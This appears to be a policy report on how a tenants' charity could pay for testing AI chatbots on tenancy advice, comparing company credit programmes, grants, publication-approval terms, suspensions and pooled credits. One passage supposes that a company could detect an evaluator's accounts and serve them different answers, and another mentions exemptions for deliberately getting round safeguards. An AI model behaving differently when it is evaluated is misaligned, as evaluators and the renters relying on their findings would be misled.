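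The programme is probably still open, but sources conflict, so a group should check OpenAI's application portal before writing a proposal. *OpenAI for Startups*, a directory entry checked on 14 September 2026, lists the researcher route as no longer offered. However, the directory mainly covers offers for startups and cites no closure notice from OpenAI. OpenAI was still inviting proposals through the portal in early August, and R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* described the programme as current at the end of July.

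OpenAI reviews applications every three months and then takes four to six weeks to deliver the credits, so a charity that just misses a review could wait more than four months. The credits expire after a year.

Anthropic makes a similar offer for a narrower range of work. Its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes credits of $1,000, and occasionally more, for research on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) that the company considers high priority. The terms don't mention an academic affiliation, but a test of tenancy advice probably falls outside those topics. Anthropic reviews applications monthly, sometimes receives thousands in a week, and doesn't reply to applicants it turns down.

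Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* lists evaluations and benchmarks as a particular interest of the programme, but applicants must belong to an academic institution or academic research organisation. Google also offers cloud computing research credits to academics and eligible nonprofit research institutions. Its startup credits exclude nonprofits and don't cover other companies' models, according to Google Cloud's *Our AI program is built to accelerate AI Startups*. A community group would therefore need a university partner.

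Some credits are for building services. Aryan, in *OpenAI to provide fresh API credits to 11 Indian non-profit organisations*, reports on a round of credits for groups such as Noora Health and Rocket Learning. A nonprofit could presumably use a few of them to test its own service, but that isn't their purpose.

### Free chat access for academics

OpenAI's largest offer to researchers gives them a chat product instead of API credits. ChatGPT for Academic Researchers will provide a year of free access to 100,000 people through 2027. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* compares each place to a $200-a-month subscription, or about $2,400 for the year at list price. The programme is more for people who use AI in science and mathematics than for people who study AI.

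Community groups can't apply to OpenAI's ChatGPT program for academic researchers. Applicants must be faculty or postdoctoral researchers who have posted a preprint in the past three years, according to the University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). They can invite up to four collaborators, but only from their own institution. OpenAI received more than 13,000 applications, requesting up to 65,000 places in total, before it started a waiting list. A lottery will fill the first 10,000 places.

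Even if a sympathetic professor typed in the charity's questions, the answers would come from an expensive product that few renters have. Nonprofit discounts on chat subscriptions make a staff tool cheaper, but they don't pay for thousands of answers through an API.

| Programme | What it gives | Can a community group without a research affiliation apply? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in API credits | Yes, if it is a nonprofit and the project counts as research |
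| Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program | $1,000 in API credits, rarely more | Possibly, but only for safety and alignment topics |
| Gemini Academic Program | API credits and higher usage limits | No |
| Google Cloud research credits | Cloud computing | No |
| Google Cloud startup credits | Cloud computing and Google's models | No |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | A year of chat access | No |

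### How far $1,000 goes

The charity is comparing two OpenAI models, two Anthropic models and DeepSeek V3.2. The 1,200 answers from OpenAI's models cost $63 at full price, so $1,000 in OpenAI credits would buy them almost 16 times, but wouldn't buy any answers from the other three models. If Anthropic also gave $1,000 in credits, the charity would have $2,000 for answers that cost $126, and would still have to pay 63 cents for DeepSeek's.

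The table shows what OpenAI's credits alone could cover if one of the three agents is OpenAI's and OpenAI's models also serve as both AI judges in the tenancy test.

| Budget | Charges the credits could cover | Share of the total | Left to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenancy, low | $35 | 0.7% | $5,107 |
| Tenancy, high | $616 | 2.8% | $21,395 |
| Agent, low | $368 | 5.8% | $5,946 |
| Agent, high | $1,000 | 3.0% | $32,244 |

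The credits run out only in the high agent case, where they cover 186 of the OpenAI agent's 400 runs. In every case, the charity must still pay for its advisers, engineer and privacy checks, and for the other companies' models. Applying may not be worthwhile, since $35 pays for only 70 minutes of an adviser's time.

Most of the $616 in the high tenancy case is for AI judges. Judging is the riskiest use of the credits, because AI judges tend to favour their own company's models. The charity should use the credits to generate answers and pay for a judge from another company.

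Free answers from one company can also distort which models a charity tests. The charity might add more of that company's models because they cost nothing, and leave out a rival that many renters use. It should choose the models before it applies for free access.

### Cash from AI companies

Companies also pay outside evaluators in cash, mainly for work on severe risks or on subjects the company has chosen. Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, launched in 2024, gives priority to tests of dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks and helping make weapons. It also invites proposals for multilingual tests, tests of social effects such as discrimination, and tools that let subject experts build evaluations without programming.

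The tenants' charity isn't an obvious candidate for the fund, and a platform like Weval would be a better one. Anthropic generally prefers tests with 1,000 or 10,000 questions to tests with 100, though it accepts small, high-quality ones. It also wants questions that are hard for models, while a renter's question about a notice period may matter a great deal even if a lawyer would find it easy.

OpenAI has run several smaller funds on single subjects. One, announced in *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), offered $5 million in total and up to $1 million per project, with applications closing in October. Applicants needed a research affiliation or significant experience in a relevant field, so an experienced youth organisation might have qualified without a university affiliation. Grants could pay for staff, but only up to 10% could go on overheads. A panel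 of internal experts and advisers chose the projects, and OpenAI said it might prefer research involving ChatGPT.

Applicants for OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026) had to develop, evaluate or challenge the company's own policy proposals. They could criticize those proposals, but OpenAI still chose the subject.

The most generous support goes to individual researchers. OpenAI (2026) announced a five-month safety fellowship with evaluation among its priorities, and put research ability ahead of formal credentials. crypto.news' *OpenAI launches paid safety fellowship* reports a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month in computing. One week's stipend would cover three-quarters of the low tenancy case. But a fellow has to produce research of wide interest, and an adviser with a full caseload can't easily leave for five months.

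### Who controls the test

Companies influence what gets tested by choosing which projects to support. OpenAI judges proposals against its research priorities, and Anthropic supports topics it considers important. If credits were the main source of help, evaluators would have good reason to study what those companies already worry about, and tenancy law would probably stay untested.

Selection rules can also be hard for outsiders to check. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave OpenAI no point for its credit programme because the company hadn't disclosed its selection criteria or a time limit for decisions. OpenAI's FAQ now gives an eligibility rule and a usual waiting time, but applicants still can't tell how the company ranks eligible proposals.

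*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. A $1,000 gift of credits is unlikely to make a charity with an income of $217,000 dependent, since it is worth less than 0.5% of that income and the charity could buy the answers itself if the company withdrew the credits.

Relying on free access is riskier for a shared platform. Running a 500-test library every month would require about $127,000 worth of AI answers a year, and a platform that got them free could lose its whole service if it annoyed a donor.

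In medicine, manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and devices reach favourable conclusions more often than other studies do. Credits for a tenancy test are a much weaker incentive than a drug trial's budget, so their effect may be far smaller, but an evaluator who relies on a company year after year could face similar pressures.

Funding can bias the published record even when every test is honest. Suppose 100 charities each test a model on 200 questions, the model would pass 80% of all such questions, and only the 50 charities with the highest scores publish. Each score has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the published scores would average about 82%. OpenAI's teen grants allow this selective publication, because the company encourages publication but doesn't require it. A charity can avoid the problem by announcing its test and promising to publish before it sees any answers.

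### Company approval of results

Evaluators who get special access often give up some control over publication. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in cash or credits, and its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that payment never depends on the results. But the assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. The company says this review is to check accuracy and protect confidential information.

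OpenAI's published contract terms treat released and unreleased models differently. One excerpt requires written approval before an assessor publishes research from its paid work. Another exempts noncommercial publications from confidentiality if their results come from a publicly available version. The community should read the exact wording before it signs, because the approval requirement could delay a warning to renters even if the confidentiality exemption would allow it.

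METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, had unusually deep access to Anthropic when it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings relied on the missing material.

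Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other AI developers. That may justify protecting research plans, but it doesn't apply to a chatbot's answer about eviction. The tenants' charity tests public products and needs no company secrets, so it should refuse credits that give the company a right to approve its results. OpenAI doesn't mention such a right in its description of its credit programme, but it asks applicants to read a separate policy on sharing and publication.

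### Account suspensions and legal protection

Recipients of credits must follow the same usage rules as other customers. OpenAI tells researchers who think it has suspended them by mistake to appeal through its help centre. Anthropic acts when the share of an organisation's prompts that break its rules passes a threshold. Google can remove access and credits at its discretion.

A tenancy test is unlikely to cause trouble with a company's filter, but a test for a domestic violence network might. Suppose the filter wrongly flags one in five messages about violence. If such messages make up 2% of a busy helpline's traffic, the filter flags 0.4% of that traffic. If every question in a test is about violence, the filter flags 20% of the test. The test then looks much worse to the company than the helpline does, even if it contains far fewer messages.

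Anthropic offers two options for people who deliberately try to get round a model's safeguards. Researchers working closely with an employee can ask for an exemption, and others can apply to a scheme that pays for reports of security flaws. Neither suits a counsellor who asks realistic questions and has no contact at the company. She can lower the risk by trying a small batch of questions first and saving every answer outside the company's service.

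A safe harbour would give evaluators firmer protection. It is a company's promise not to punish people who test its products in good faith and follow reasonable rules, such as reporting dangerous flaws privately first. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on what they disclose, including whether they publish their policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators.

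A company is more likely to suspend a small community's account than to sue it, and a suspension during a test could also cut off a chatbot that the group runs for its clients. A useful safe harbour would therefore protect against suspensions as well as lawsuits, with a named contact and a quick appeal. It would also have to cover groups without a university affiliation, since they are the least able to pay a lawyer.

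A company can't extend this promise to everyone who calls their work research, because someone could claim to be testing a model while using it to plan a crime. It could instead let groups register a test in advance by describing the questions and giving the number of requests. A group could easily describe a counselling test without revealing the exact questions.

### The companies' case

Companies have good arguments for helping evaluators directly. OpenAI argues that outside assessors protect it from blind spots and from confirming what it already believes.

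Credits are also cheap for AI companies to give. A company's list price is normally higher than the computing cost of one more answer, and both OpenAI and Anthropic already sell delayed answers at half price. An award of $1,000 in credits therefore probably costs the company well under $1,000, so it may be willing to give credits to many more groups than it would give cash.

Speed is a weaker argument for credits. Anthropic reviews applications monthly, which is faster than many grant programmes, but a charity with a payment card can buy $63 of answers the same afternoon. Credits save time only for groups whose rules make it hard to spend even small amounts on software.

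Companies can offer access to a model before its release, which money can't buy. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply for this access. A community that tested a model early could report a wrong notice period before any renter relied on it. But neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's $1,000 programme includes unreleased models, and OpenAI's contract terms treat their answers as confidential. The community would also need to repeat the test after release.

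Commercial motives probably explain part of the generosity. *OpenAI for Startups* values Anthropic's offer to startups at up to $45,000 in discounts and credits, which is 45 times the usual award to a researcher. A startup may become a large customer, while a tenants' charity will never buy much.

### Pooled credits

An independent body could reduce these conflicts by collecting credits from several companies and awarding them itself. Each company would promise a yearly amount and give up any right to choose projects, approve results or take back credits after an award. A community would apply once and could then test every company's models.

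The body would publish its selection criteria and decision dates, which Stanford CRFM found missing from OpenAI's programme. It could also send requests through its own accounts so a company wouldn't know which community was testing it. Communities would have to publish their results, including those that made a model look good, and name the companies that contributed.

The amounts needed are small. At full price, the answers for 1,000 tenancy tests would cost about $127,000 a year, with OpenAI and Anthropic each contributing $63,000. Each share equals 63 full awards under either company's present programme. When a small group receives an individual award, most of the credits expire before the group can use them.

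A national association of advice charities could try a limited version now. Anthropic lets a research programme hold credits in one account and share them among its members, and $1,000 would pay for Anthropic's part of 15 tenancy tests. The association would still need a topic that Anthropic accepts. OpenAI ties credits to the account and institution named in the application and doesn't let recipients transfer them.

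Pooling doesn't remove every conflict. A company could still leave the scheme after a bad year, so the body should ask for commitments of at least three years. A company could also recognise the body's accounts and treat their requests differently. The charity can check for this by putting 40 of its questions to the same model from an ordinary paid account, which would cost about $3.40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. That would reveal only a large difference, but the body could detect a smaller one by running the check across many tests.

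Cash contributions would work better than credits. With cash, the body could buy answers from any company, including small hosts of open-weight models, and the money wouldn't expire. It could also pay people for their time. A pool of only credits would mostly help groups that already have an engineer and advisers with time to spare.
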